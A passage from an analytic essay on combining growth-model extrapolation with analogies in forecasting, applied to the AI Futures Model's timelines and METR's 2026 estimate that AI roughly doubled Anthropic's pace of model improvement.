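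Gilboa and colleagues argue that this is fair to the surviving sequences, even though each has ten correct predictions behind it and the analogies for quarter 11 have none. A forecaster who gave every sequence the same weight knew in advance that some would survive. They also point out that any other small family of conjectures with a prediction for each period could replace analogies, so the theorem is not evidence that analogies predict well. Choosing weights that do best in the worst case does not avoid the problem, because those weights support every outcome equally and are therefore useless for prediction.

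### When growth models keep their weight

The theorem's conclusion doesn't apply to a forecaster who has good reason to concentrate weight on a few curves. Suppose three sequences share a weight of 0.9 equally. The first is yes in all 20 quarters, the second is yes for 15 quarters and then no, and the third is yes for five and then no. After ten quarters of yes, the first two remain, with a total weight of 0.6, more than 100 times that of the analogies. If either is right, it still has its weight of 0.3 at the end, when the analogies have only 0.01. But if quarter 11 is a no, all three sequences are ruled out and the forecaster has only the analogies.

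Concentrating weight on a short list of growth models therefore helps only if the list includes the true process, and the forecaster has to justify the list with something other than the ten observations. The growth models' advantage over analogies also doesn't help the forecaster choose between the two remaining curves, which agree until quarter 15. Forecasters using METR's data face a similar problem.

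Real growth models allow for error, which complicates the theorem because a correct model can still lose weight. Suppose the forecaster puts the 0.9 on a model in which each quarter has a 75% chance of yes, and the model is right. The probability it assigns to the exact sequence observed still shrinks with every quarter. After seven yeses and three noes, the model's weight is about 0.002, less than half that of the analogies. Gilboa and colleagues discuss a similar case and suggest predicting averages instead of exact sequences.

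A Bayesian can also reply that the mistake is spreading probability evenly over sequences. Laplace's prior, which treats every underlying rate of success as equally likely, violates the ignorance assumption because it gives a sequence of 20 yeses far more weight than a typical mixed one. After seven yeses in ten quarters, it gives a 67% chance of another yes, the same as the forecaster who added analogies. But this prior assumes that the order of the answers doesn't matter, which would be wrong if the trend had recently changed.

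### Simple and complex processes

Gayer and Gilboa (2012), in *Analogies and Theories*, ask whether theories or analogies carry more weight in the long run. They define a theory as a rule that a computer program could follow to make a prediction in every period. There are infinitely many such theories, but the forecaster can list them and give each some weight. If one of them describes the process exactly, it keeps its starting weight forever. Each new period has its own set of relevant analogies, and because all analogies together have a finite weight, the weight of each new set goes to zero, so theories eventually outweigh analogies.

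If no program describes the process, analogies eventually outweigh theories in almost all cases, provided that the weight on analogies does not fall too fast. Gayer and Gilboa give the example of weather, where forecasters have good models for a day ahead but rely on past averages for a year ahead. "Almost all" is measured by treating sequences as if they came from repeated coin tosses. Gayer and Gilboa state that this measure represents neither the actual process nor the forecaster's beliefs, so the result is not evidence that AI progress is too complex for a theory. Forecasters also can't use the result to predict when the weight will shift. If the right theory is complicated and starts with little weight, analogies may outweigh it for a long time before it overtakes them.

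The result changes when people's predictions determine the outcome. If all drivers expect others to keep right, they will keep right too, and the theory that people keep right will survive. AI progress may be partly like this, since companies build data centers because they expect AI to keep improving. But in a mixed process with a constant chance of random shocks, every exact theory fails eventually. Gayer and Gilboa expect forecasters of such processes to adopt a theory, abandon it after a shock, rely on analogies for a while, and then adopt another theory.

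### After a surprise

The theories in these models make exact predictions. *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty* (Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson, 2020) also allows theories that give probabilities. An outcome's support is then the similarity of past cases that had this outcome, plus the credence-weighted average of the probabilities the theories give it.

Their main example is a forecast made after the attacks of 11 September 2001, while the New York Stock Exchange was closed. An analyst predicted a 7% fall on reopening, based on the drop after Pearl Harbor and similar attacks, and was nearly right. There was little reason to rely on the analyst's theories from the day before, which would have given the attacks almost no probability. But this is only one success, and the same precedent can support a different message. HEC Paris' *Black Swans Upend Logic* (2025) mentions a columnist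 who reassured investors that week by recalling how resilient share prices had been after Pearl Harbor. The analyst may have been right about the first days and the columnist about a longer period, so a forecaster has to specify which outcome of a past case is relevant.

Suppose a forecaster gives theories a weight of 0.9 and cases a weight of 0.1, then multiplies the theories' weight by the probability they gave to each outcome. A surprising outcome with a probability of 1 in 2,400 reduces the theories' weight to 0.0004, so cases dominate. But four ordinary outcomes with a probability of one half each also reduce it to 0.056, below the weight of the cases. Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson's updating formula avoids this by rescaling the theories' credences to add up to one after every case. Taken literally, the formula never lowers the theories' total weight after a surprise, and cases gain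 weight only if they closely resemble the new problem.

A predictive check works better than either version. In the three-model example, a forecaster could decide in advance to keep the weights unchanged after an unremarkable result such as 12 hours, and to move most of the weight to analogies after a 1-in-2,400 result such as 40 hours. Past technologies would then help divide up the catch-all by showing how often a jump led to lasting faster growth or a return to the old pace.

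The shift need not be permanent. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler describe people who use a probabilistic model until something unexpected happens, then reason from rules and cases until they have enough data for a new model.

### Analogies as priors

Bayesians have another reply, which is to put the analogies inside the model. In a hierarchical model, each technology has its own growth rate, and these rates follow a distribution that the forecaster estimates from past technologies. That distribution is the prior for the new technology. If both the distribution and the measurement errors are normal, the estimate for the new technology is

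estimate = w · x + (1 − w) · μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here x is the growth rate measured from the technology's own record, s is its standard error, μ is the average rate of past technologies, and τ is the spread of their rates.

For example, suppose past benchmarks improved by 2 doublings a year on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A new benchmark has so far improved by 4 doublings a year, with a standard error of 1. The weight w on the new benchmark's own record is then 0.5, and the estimate is 3 doublings a year, or 8-fold growth. Once further data cut the standard error to 0.25, w rises to 0.94 and the estimate to 3.9 doublings, or nearly 15-fold growth. The forecaster thus moves from analogies toward the benchmark's own record without having to decide when to switch.

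Lenk and Rao (1990), in *New Models from Old*, used this method to forecast sales of new durable goods. Each product followed an S-shaped sales curve, and a varied set of earlier products supplied the prior for the parameters. The forecast came entirely from that prior before a launch, then adapted to the product as sales data arrived. The methods they compared it with either used a less suitable linear model or gave reasonable forecasts only after sales growth had begun to slow. An early forecast matters even more for AI, since nobody knows when its growth will slow. In one example, *Forecasting the penetration of a new product* takes the prior for color television from black-and-white television alone. One past product can suggest the shape of the curve, but the forecaster has to judge how far the new product might depart from it.

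Analogies can also supply the chance that a growth model stops working. Lindy's law gave a 22% chance that a seven-year trend ends within two years. Suppose a milestone has a 90% chance of arriving in that time if the trend holds and a 20% chance if it breaks. The overall probability is

0.78 × 0.90 + 0.22 × 0.20 = 0.746, or about 75%

If the forecaster dates the trend from 2024, the chance of a break is 40% and the overall probability of reaching the milestone is 62%. The 20% chance of reaching it after a break may also be too low, because a trend can break upwards. If half of all breaks are speed-ups, and the milestone has a 95% chance after a speed-up and 20% after a slowdown, the chance after a break is 57.5% and the overall probability is 83%.

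Bordley (2014), in *Reference Class Forecasting*, estimated the health-care costs of an employee benefit plan by taking the prior from a reference class and the likelihood from a statistical model. The combined forecast had lower variance and lower error than either method alone. Treating two sources as separate evidence normally reduces variance, so the lower error is the more interesting result, but it comes from one application.

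Hierarchical models address much of the criticism of Bayesian reasoning because they estimate the prior from comparable cases, rather than relying on a guess or an even spread. Forecasters still have to choose those cases. The formula treats AI as another draw from the population of past technologies. If AI's growth rate is far outside that population, the population average pulls the estimate in the wrong direction until there are enough data on AI to outweigh it.

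### Double counting

Combining the methods can lead a forecaster to count the same evidence twice. For example, a forecaster might use chips and solar power to set the prior for AI's growth rate, then raise the resulting forecast because those technologies kept growing. Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson account for this by giving past cases no extra weight if the theories already contain all the information in them. Cases regain weight when a new problem makes them relevant in a way the theories did not cover.

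Suppose a growth model gives a milestone a 90% chance, or odds of 9 to 1, and an analogy gives it 75%, or 3 to 1. If the two rest on independent evidence and the prior odds were even, the forecaster should multiply the odds and get 27 to 1, or 96%. If the analogy only repeats evidence that the growth model has already used, multiplying would overstate the chance, which is still 90%. The forecaster should therefore list the data behind each forecast before multiplying. For example, a growth model fitted to METR's horizons and a Lindy estimate based on the age of METR's trend use mostly the same data.

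### Averaging forecasts

Averaging the two forecasts in the example gives 82.5%. An average always lies between the forecasts, so counting shared evidence twice can't push it past both. Averaging is therefore safe when the forecaster doesn't know how much evidence the forecasts share, but too cautious when they are independent.

The weights for such an average could come from each method's past accuracy. In practice, simple averages often forecast better than averages weighted this way, a result economists call the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) cites a comparison by James Stock and Mark Watson in which the best weighting schemes adapted little or not at all to the data.

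The usual explanation is that estimating the weights adds error. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have independent errors with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2. For a weight w on the first, the variance of the combined error is

w² · 1² + (1 − w)² · 1.2²

The best weight is 0.59, which gives a variance of 0.59. Equal weights give 0.61, so knowing the best weight would reduce the variance by only 3%. If the forecaster estimates the weight from a short record and typically misses by 0.2, the variance rises to about 0.69. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes work by Graham Elliott showing that the possible gains from the best weights are often too small to offset the error in estimating them.

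*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that changes in the underlying process make estimated weights unstable. The method that predicted AI best before 2024 may not have been the best afterwards. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds that noise in the underlying models can easily hide the difference between two sets of weights, so a forecaster may not know from the track record which set is better.

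Equal weights are a poor choice when one method is clearly worse. If the standard deviations in the example were 1 and 3, equal weights would give a variance of 2.5, compared with 0.9 for the best weights and 1 for the better forecast alone. A forecaster should therefore exclude weak methods before averaging.

### Data points and free parameters

The choice between growth models and analogies depends partly on how many observations the growth model has for each parameter. In Farmer and Lafond's error formula, the factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) accounts for uncertainty about the size of yearly shocks, where m is the number of past changes observed. The factor is 1.17 with 15 changes and 2 with five, and with three the expected squared error is infinite. Pooling the errors of many technologies helps because the pooled estimate replaces a poor one from a single short record.

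Wright and Stern (2015), in *Forecasting New Product Trial with Analogous Series*, tested this by forecasting how many people would have tried a new consumer product or drug by the end of its first year. One method fitted a growth curve to the product's early data. The other used the average pattern of earlier launches. By week 13, for example, those launches had reached an average of 31% of their year-end level, so the forecast was the new product's week-13 level divided by 0.31. The table shows the average error in the year-end forecast, using the growth curve that did best overall.

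| Products | Data used | Fitted curve | Earlier launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 national launches | 13 weeks | 28% | 13% |
| 12 national launches | 26 weeks | 9% | 6% |
| 34 further drugs | 13 weeks | 28% | 26% |
| 34 further drugs | 26 weeks | 15% | 13% |

Using earlier launches helped most when data were scarce, but the 13% error is probably too low. The same method had an error of 26% at week 12 and 18% at week 16, and the week-13 values for the American products were interpolated. On the 34 further drugs, using earlier launches improved the year-end forecast by only two points, although it reduced errors along the way to year-end by about 40%. In 19 controlled test markets, the two methods tied at 13 weeks.

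The method is a mixture, using the product's own sales to set the level of the curve and past launches only for its shape. AI forecasters could try the same with benchmarks, taking the shape from old benchmarks and the current score from the new one. A benchmark curve would end at 100%, but the time horizon has no known final level that could be used to scale its curve.

AI growth models often have many parameters relative to the available data. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, the spline version of the base-and-reasoning model has 12 spline coefficients, but the analysis includes only 15 frontier systems. Under the earlier guideline of five observations per parameter, even an exponential needs about 15 systems to estimate its starting level, growth rate and error size. With fewer systems, the forecaster should take some of these values from past cases. Gilboa, Samuelson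 and Schmeidler (2009) also argue in *A Unified Model of Induction*, an early draft of the unified theory, that reasoning from cases can reduce overfitting, which means fitting a model to noise.

### Forecast range and stability

A growth model also becomes less reliable as the forecast extends further beyond the data. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, when the forecast horizon τ is longer than the data record m, most of the squared error comes from misjudging the trend, because τ²/m is greater than τ. At these horizons, the growth rates of other technologies become more useful.

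Forecasters reach this point in about three years, toward the end of 2029, for a trend that began in 2024, and in about seven years for one that began in 2019. Both figures are upper limits because the formula assumes that the average growth rate never changes. Because the shape of the curve is uncertain, forecasters have reason to turn to analogies sooner.

Fifteen systems are enough to fit a rough exponential only if the same process produced them all. A forecaster who accepts that Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025 has about a year of data on the new pace, and should rely more on analogies until more systems come out. The earlier data are still useful for estimating measurement error, which may not have changed.

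### Comparable cases and causal knowledge

Moving weight to analogies helps only if the cases are good. Choosing between a broad reference class and a narrow one resembles deciding how many parameters a statistical model should have, and *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* proposes using statistical model selection to choose the class. These methods need enough cases to test the choice, as in property valuation, one of the essay's examples.

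Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, argue that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once but cannot solve it for a single one. A forecast of when AI will reach a one-month horizon is a single prediction. For such cases, *Inductive inference with incompleteness* (2022) offers a cautious alternative, in which one outcome is called more likely than another only if every defensible weighting of the evidence agrees. In the earlier example with chips, solar power and aircraft, one forecaster gave continued growth an 80% chance and the other gave it 50%. They can agree only that growth is at least as likely as levelling off.

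Causal knowledge can matter more than any of these conditions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits straight lines and four-parameter S-shaped curves to the best scores on AI benchmarks. Since no score can exceed 100%, a forecaster knows that growth must level off even if all the data so far lie on a straight line. A known limit on electricity supply could play a similar role for the time horizon, but the forecaster would also need to know how much capability a given amount of electricity provides. Otherwise, the limit is a reason to consider an S-shaped curve but does not determine its ceiling.

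These conditions may favor growth models for next year's forecast and analogies for 2030. But changing the weights by hand from year to year can produce contradictions. Suppose growth models give a milestone a 70% chance by the end of 2029 and 80% by the end of 2030, while analogies give it 30% and 40%. A forecaster who puts 80% of the weight on growth models for the first date and 40% for the second gets probabilities of 62% and 56%. The second probability can't be lower than the first, because a milestone reached by the end of 2029 has also been reached by the end of 2030.

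A model that includes a chance of the trend breaking avoids this. Under Lindy's law, the chance that the trend has ended grows with the forecast range, so the forecast relies less on the current trend at longer ranges. As long as the forecaster uses the same model for every date, the probability of having reached the milestone cannot fall from one date to a later one.

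## A growth model surprised by evidence: the AI Futures Model in 2026

The AI Futures Model takes the dates of all its milestones from the same simulations, so its probabilities for different years cannot contradict one another in this way. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), some of whom later worked on the model, described in the well-known scenario *AI 2027* how AI might take over its own development during 2027. They considered that year the most likely, although their median dates were later. In November 2026, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given such a large speed-up less than a 4% chance.

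### How the model works

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the model in December 2025, describes three stages of AI progress at a leading AI company. In the first, AI takes over coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI so capable that the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the second, AI acquires research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments. This stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher, which has the taste of the best human researcher and makes the company's human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or stalls for lack of computing power.

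Capability in the model depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Better AI speeds up research, which makes the software more efficient and so improves the AI further. Progress accelerates if this loop is strong enough, and slows if chip production, investment or hiring slows. In the third stage, the outcome depends mainly on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

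Each simulation draws a value for every parameter from distributions chosen by one of the authors. The share of simulations that reach a milestone by a given date is the model's probability under that author's distributions. According to the post, some of the distributions rest on data and the others are intuitive guesses. The simulations cover uncertainty about the parameters thoroughly, but they cover uncertainty about the model's structure only where a parameter controls the shape of a curve.

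The December version forecast full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. In a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project blog, one author looked forward to good data on these early speed-ups, which would help test the model.

### Dating full coding automation from the time horizon

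The model needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. At first, the authors made this estimate by extending METR's time-horizon trend to a horizon they judged long enough.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because of METR's new task suite and newly tested systems. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. At 4 months per doubling, that cut removes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months, so roughly a third of the revision came from a new judgment about the required horizon.

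The assumed shape of the curve matters even more and largely determines the forecast date. In 2025, the blogger titotal criticized the superexponential option in the authors' earlier model, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The starting horizon has little effect on when such a curve reaches infinity. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the horizon takes about 22 months to grow from one hour to a working month, and about 35 months if it starts at one second. Starting with a horizon 3,600 times shorter therefore delays the forecast by only 13 months, compared with nearly four years if every doubling took 4 months. The blogger also saw little evidence for the superexponential shape. The authors revised the model in June 2025, but titotal thought most of the objections still stood.

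The modelers reply that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must eventually become infinite. That is a reason to expect the trend to bend upward at some point, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. They also let users choose exponential or even slower growth. By August 2026, they were listing disagreement over the superexponential shape among the "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method.

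Ramez Naam's comparison with company data suggests that horizons on benchmarks are 33 to 41 times longer than on real work inside OpenAI and Google. If so, the real-work trend is about five doublings behind. At 4 months per doubling, an Automated Coder would arrive 20 or 21 months later than the benchmark trend implies. By contrast, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* finds that the 50% horizon seems to be about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks, which is equivalent to being 17 months ahead.

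An Automated Coder would have to do both kinds of work, so its arrival date should depend on the harder kind. But Kokotajlo's one-year requirement is measured on METR's scale and may already allow for some of the gap. Nobody knows how much, which is a good reason not to rely on the time horizon alone.

### Coding speed-up and revenue

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to date the Automated Coder. They prefer the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In the simple version of the method, with d as the doubling time, the wait is

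d · log₂( (uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1) )

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The next table shows how the date changes with the present uplift.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study | 44 months | spring 2030 |
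| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 13 months | September 2027 |

The doubling time also depends on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos system was above the long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of deference to researchers who thought growth was slower.

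Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. The authors reply that a steady bias would not change the growth rate, which is true if people always overstate the gain by the same factor. But the starting level would still be wrong, and a threefold overstatement of the gain makes the forecast eight months too early. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Previous METR research had also found that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

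The other new method uses the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. The forecaster extends this relationship and guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers.

Each author weighted the three methods, giving the most weight to uplift, and the model mixed the resulting forecasts. This resembles Bayesian model averaging, except that the authors set the weights by judgment instead of deriving them from marginal likelihoods.

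Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident as a result. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Kokotajlo supplied the guesses for all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views.

### Grading the pace of *AI 2027*

The many numerical predictions in *AI 2027* allowed a further check. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the actual pace of progress with the scenario's. A score of 50% means that a quantity changed half as fast as predicted. The overall score, averaged over categories of prediction, was about 65%. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

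By August, the authors' estimate was roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged. The uplift for AI software research as a whole, not just for coding, was one of the weakest areas, partly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of what that uplift was at the start of the scenario. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

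### Allowing for unknown errors

The authors also adjusted the model's output by hand. With Halstead's parameters, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and reduced the probabilities to 60% and 80%. Someone would make the same cut who gave the model a 20% chance of being badly wrong and, in that case, expected an Automated Coder by 2030 with a probability of 20% and by 2035 with a probability of 40%:

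0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

Lifland also moved the forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Lifland had made a similar adjustment to the 2025 model, forecasting 2030 instead of the model's median of December 2028, and thought the later date had held up better. Kokotajlo moved the forecast earlier by one month.

Halstead and Lifland thus expected unknown errors to make AI arrive later than the model implied. This is reasonable because large projects are often delayed, but errors can also make AI arrive earlier. For example, Halstead had noted rumors that AI companies had room for rapid gains in pretraining, which could put progress in 2026 above trend. The model did not account for this precisely, and its input data were last updated in December 2025.

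### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although it used Anthropic's AI for free.

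The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which covers unreleased systems as well as public ones. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the frontier on this index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

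When METR included systems from all developers, the ratio was only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up, or its systems may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR's overall estimate was still about double the earlier pace, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In the interviews, one researcher said some ideas used to take a day or two just to code and run. AI now does that work, so the researcher tries more of them.

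Outsiders can check the 1.9 against a published graph, but they have to take most of the case for the 80% on trust because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic said it redacted information that could speed up its competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were quite uncertain about it. The redacted material may therefore be stronger than the public case but still inconclusive.

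In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz was surprised that the finding surprised so many people, including METR. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But six weeks before the assessment, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, so forecasters who trusted the companies' own statements had less reason to be surprised.

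### How large the surprise was

The AI Futures Model forecasts how much AI speeds up progress, and METR estimated the total acceleration from all causes. The part due to AI is

1 + (AI's share of the acceleration) × (total speed-up − 1)

With METR's figures, this is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also put it at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, they had published new forecasts from the model. Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026.

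When the authors used the model to approximately reproduce the *AI 2027* scenario, the scenario reached this speed-up only in about April 2027. By this measure, the world was five months ahead of the scenario, although in August it had seemed to be moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Both comparisons can be right, since the August grading averaged many quantities and the November one used a single quantity that depends heavily on METR's 80% time horizon.

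A speed-up of 1.7 in overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in the work of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much larger, starting from a doubling of overall progress. Training compute, which AI has not sped up, accounts for part of normal progress. Software must therefore improve two to three times as fast as before to double the total. Cotra then assumes that software progress depends equally on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments:

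software progress ∝ √(labor × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labor has to increase 4- to 9-fold (the square of 2 to 3). Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes even more labor. Cotra's final estimate is about tenfold, close to the roughly 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report.

The result is sensitive to the assumption that labor and compute matter equally. If labor had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the required increase would be 2.7- to 4.8-fold before allowing for harder ideas. Agreement with the staff reports somewhat supports Cotra's version, but METR's doubts about such surveys apply here too.

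### Filtering the old simulations

One response was to keep the model and its parameter distributions but discard every simulation that did not match the new evidence. This is a crude way of applying Bayes' rule, in which each simulation either keeps its full weight or loses all of it. Among simulations with an AI speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027.

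That date depends on very few simulations. If Kokotajlo's version ran 10,000 times, fewer than 400 simulations would reach a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. Those that do have unusual parameter values, and filtering cannot show whether those values explain the actual speed-up. In the median remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If the speed-up actually came from better coding, these simulations overestimate AI's research taste and place the superhuman researcher too early.

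When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later because the remaining simulations climbed less steeply between May and November. The forecast date is not very robust, since one more rough estimate changed it.

Filtering also assumes that the model is sound and that 2026 was merely an unlikely draw from it. Suppose a forecaster had given the model a 20% chance of being badly wrong, the figure that would explain Halstead's adjustment, and thought that a speed-up of 1.7 or more had a 30% chance in that case. If the speed-up is real, the probability that the model is badly wrong rises to

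0.2 × 0.30 / (0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.04) = 65%

The 30% is invented, but even at 10% the result is 38%. The forecaster should then look for a better model as well as better parameters, as with any set of models that may be misspecified.

### Simpler extrapolations

The authors also responded by setting most of the model aside and extending individual trends. The next table compares the results with those of the filtered model.

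| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Self-reported labor uplift, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |

The straight line for research taste is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model that assumes the recent pace continues without accelerating. It gives either July or September, depending on whether it allows for parameter uncertainty. The method based on uplift per ECI point gives December if the self-reported uplift is accurate, and July if AI was providing no meaningful help a year earlier.

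A separate toy model by Davidson predicts superintelligence in about a year, which implies a superhuman researcher sometime in 2027. It assumes that AI can keep accelerating its own progress through software alone.

Most of the simple extrapolations leave out the additional speed-up from future automation, which should make their forecasts too late. They avoid the assumptions that failed in the full model, but they are not independent of one another because they use much of the same data from Anthropic. An error in the self-reports would make the slowest method's forecast too early, and an error in METR's 80% would affect the filtered model most.

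The dates in the table span about 16 months, and all but one are in 2027. The authors used judgment to combine the results of both approaches with other evidence, and all now forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors.

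### What the model may have got wrong

Lifland and colleagues tried changing the model's parameters and structure, but could not reach strong conclusions about what had failed. One of their leading candidates for the failure concerns coding by AIs close to the Automated Coder level. Their calculations imply that each ECI point has recently raised research uplift by a larger factor than before. In the August model, the uplift minus 1 grows almost exponentially at first, then faster as AI approaches full coding automation. The acceleration could therefore have come early because AIs were closer to that milestone than the team thought.

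Kokotajlo's August estimate of the present uplift may also have been much too low. Cotra's tenfold figure is for all research labor, and the authors expect the uplift to be higher for coding alone. With a starting uplift of 10 in November 2026 instead of 2 in August, Kokotajlo's other estimates give a wait of 5 · log₂(19/9) = 5.4 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about April 2027. That is 13 months earlier than the same method gave before.

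Research taste is another possibility. The authors used it to forecast what would happen after coding was automated, not when the Automated Coder would arrive. In August, Halstead noted preliminary results from the evaluator P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on taste tasks with checkable answers. Because of this research, Lifland had already raised one estimate of how quickly taste improves.

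All three explanations would bring the milestones forward, but by different amounts. If AI is near full coding automation but still has poor taste, the first stage will end soon and the second could take a while. If its taste is already good, both stages could be short. Forecasters could distinguish these cases by measuring coding and taste separately, but not from a single speed-up figure.

### Other readings of the same evidence

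The surprise also depends on whether METR's figures are right. The next table shows AI's contribution, calculated with the formula, for several estimates of the total speed-up.

| Total speed-up | AI's share 80% | AI's share 50% | AI's share 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (METR, Anthropic's systems) | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.18 |
| 1.63 (dprkay, with a jump at Mythos) | 1.50 | 1.32 | 1.13 |
| 1.4 (METR, all developers) | 1.32 | 1.20 | 1.08 |

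The reanalysis by dprkay combines a jump at Mythos with a steeper slope afterwards. The new slope is 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if Mythos took ten weeks to start helping researchers. A jump raises all later scores once but does not make them grow faster, so part of the apparent acceleration would not continue. Mowshowitz replies that someone looking only at public systems could believe there was just a jump, but that the unreleased systems rule this out. His reply does not rule out dprkay's combination of a jump and a steeper slope.

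Even dprkay does not find this reassuring. dprkay favors the hypothesis that progress ran at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice that pace. A straight line on the AECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, so several lines, each steeper than the last, would mean superexponential growth. However, dprkay notes that the error bars are large enough that the pattern could be noise.

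According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. This explanation leaves the total speed-up unchanged but lowers AI's share of it. If that share is 20%, AI's contribution is 1.18, which is within the range Greenblatt expected, so there is no surprise to explain with the AI Futures Model. METR accepts that other factors probably contributed at the start. They disagree about what has kept progress fast since then, and most of METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted.

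METR's second publication that day, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), gives some indication of how it read the private data. METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July systems was low, but finds it plausible that those systems had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The same people drew both conclusions from the same data, so this is not independent confirmation.

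A forecaster can also ask how much METR's estimate should count against a model that gave it a low probability. In the earlier example with a 20% chance of a bad model, the prior probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more was 9.2%. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of reporting such a speed-up if it was real and a 10% chance if it was not. The probability that it is real would then be about 45%. Filtering the simulations amounts to treating it as certain, which is justified only if the forecaster trusts METR more than this or had less confidence in the model to begin with.

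### Which beliefs should change

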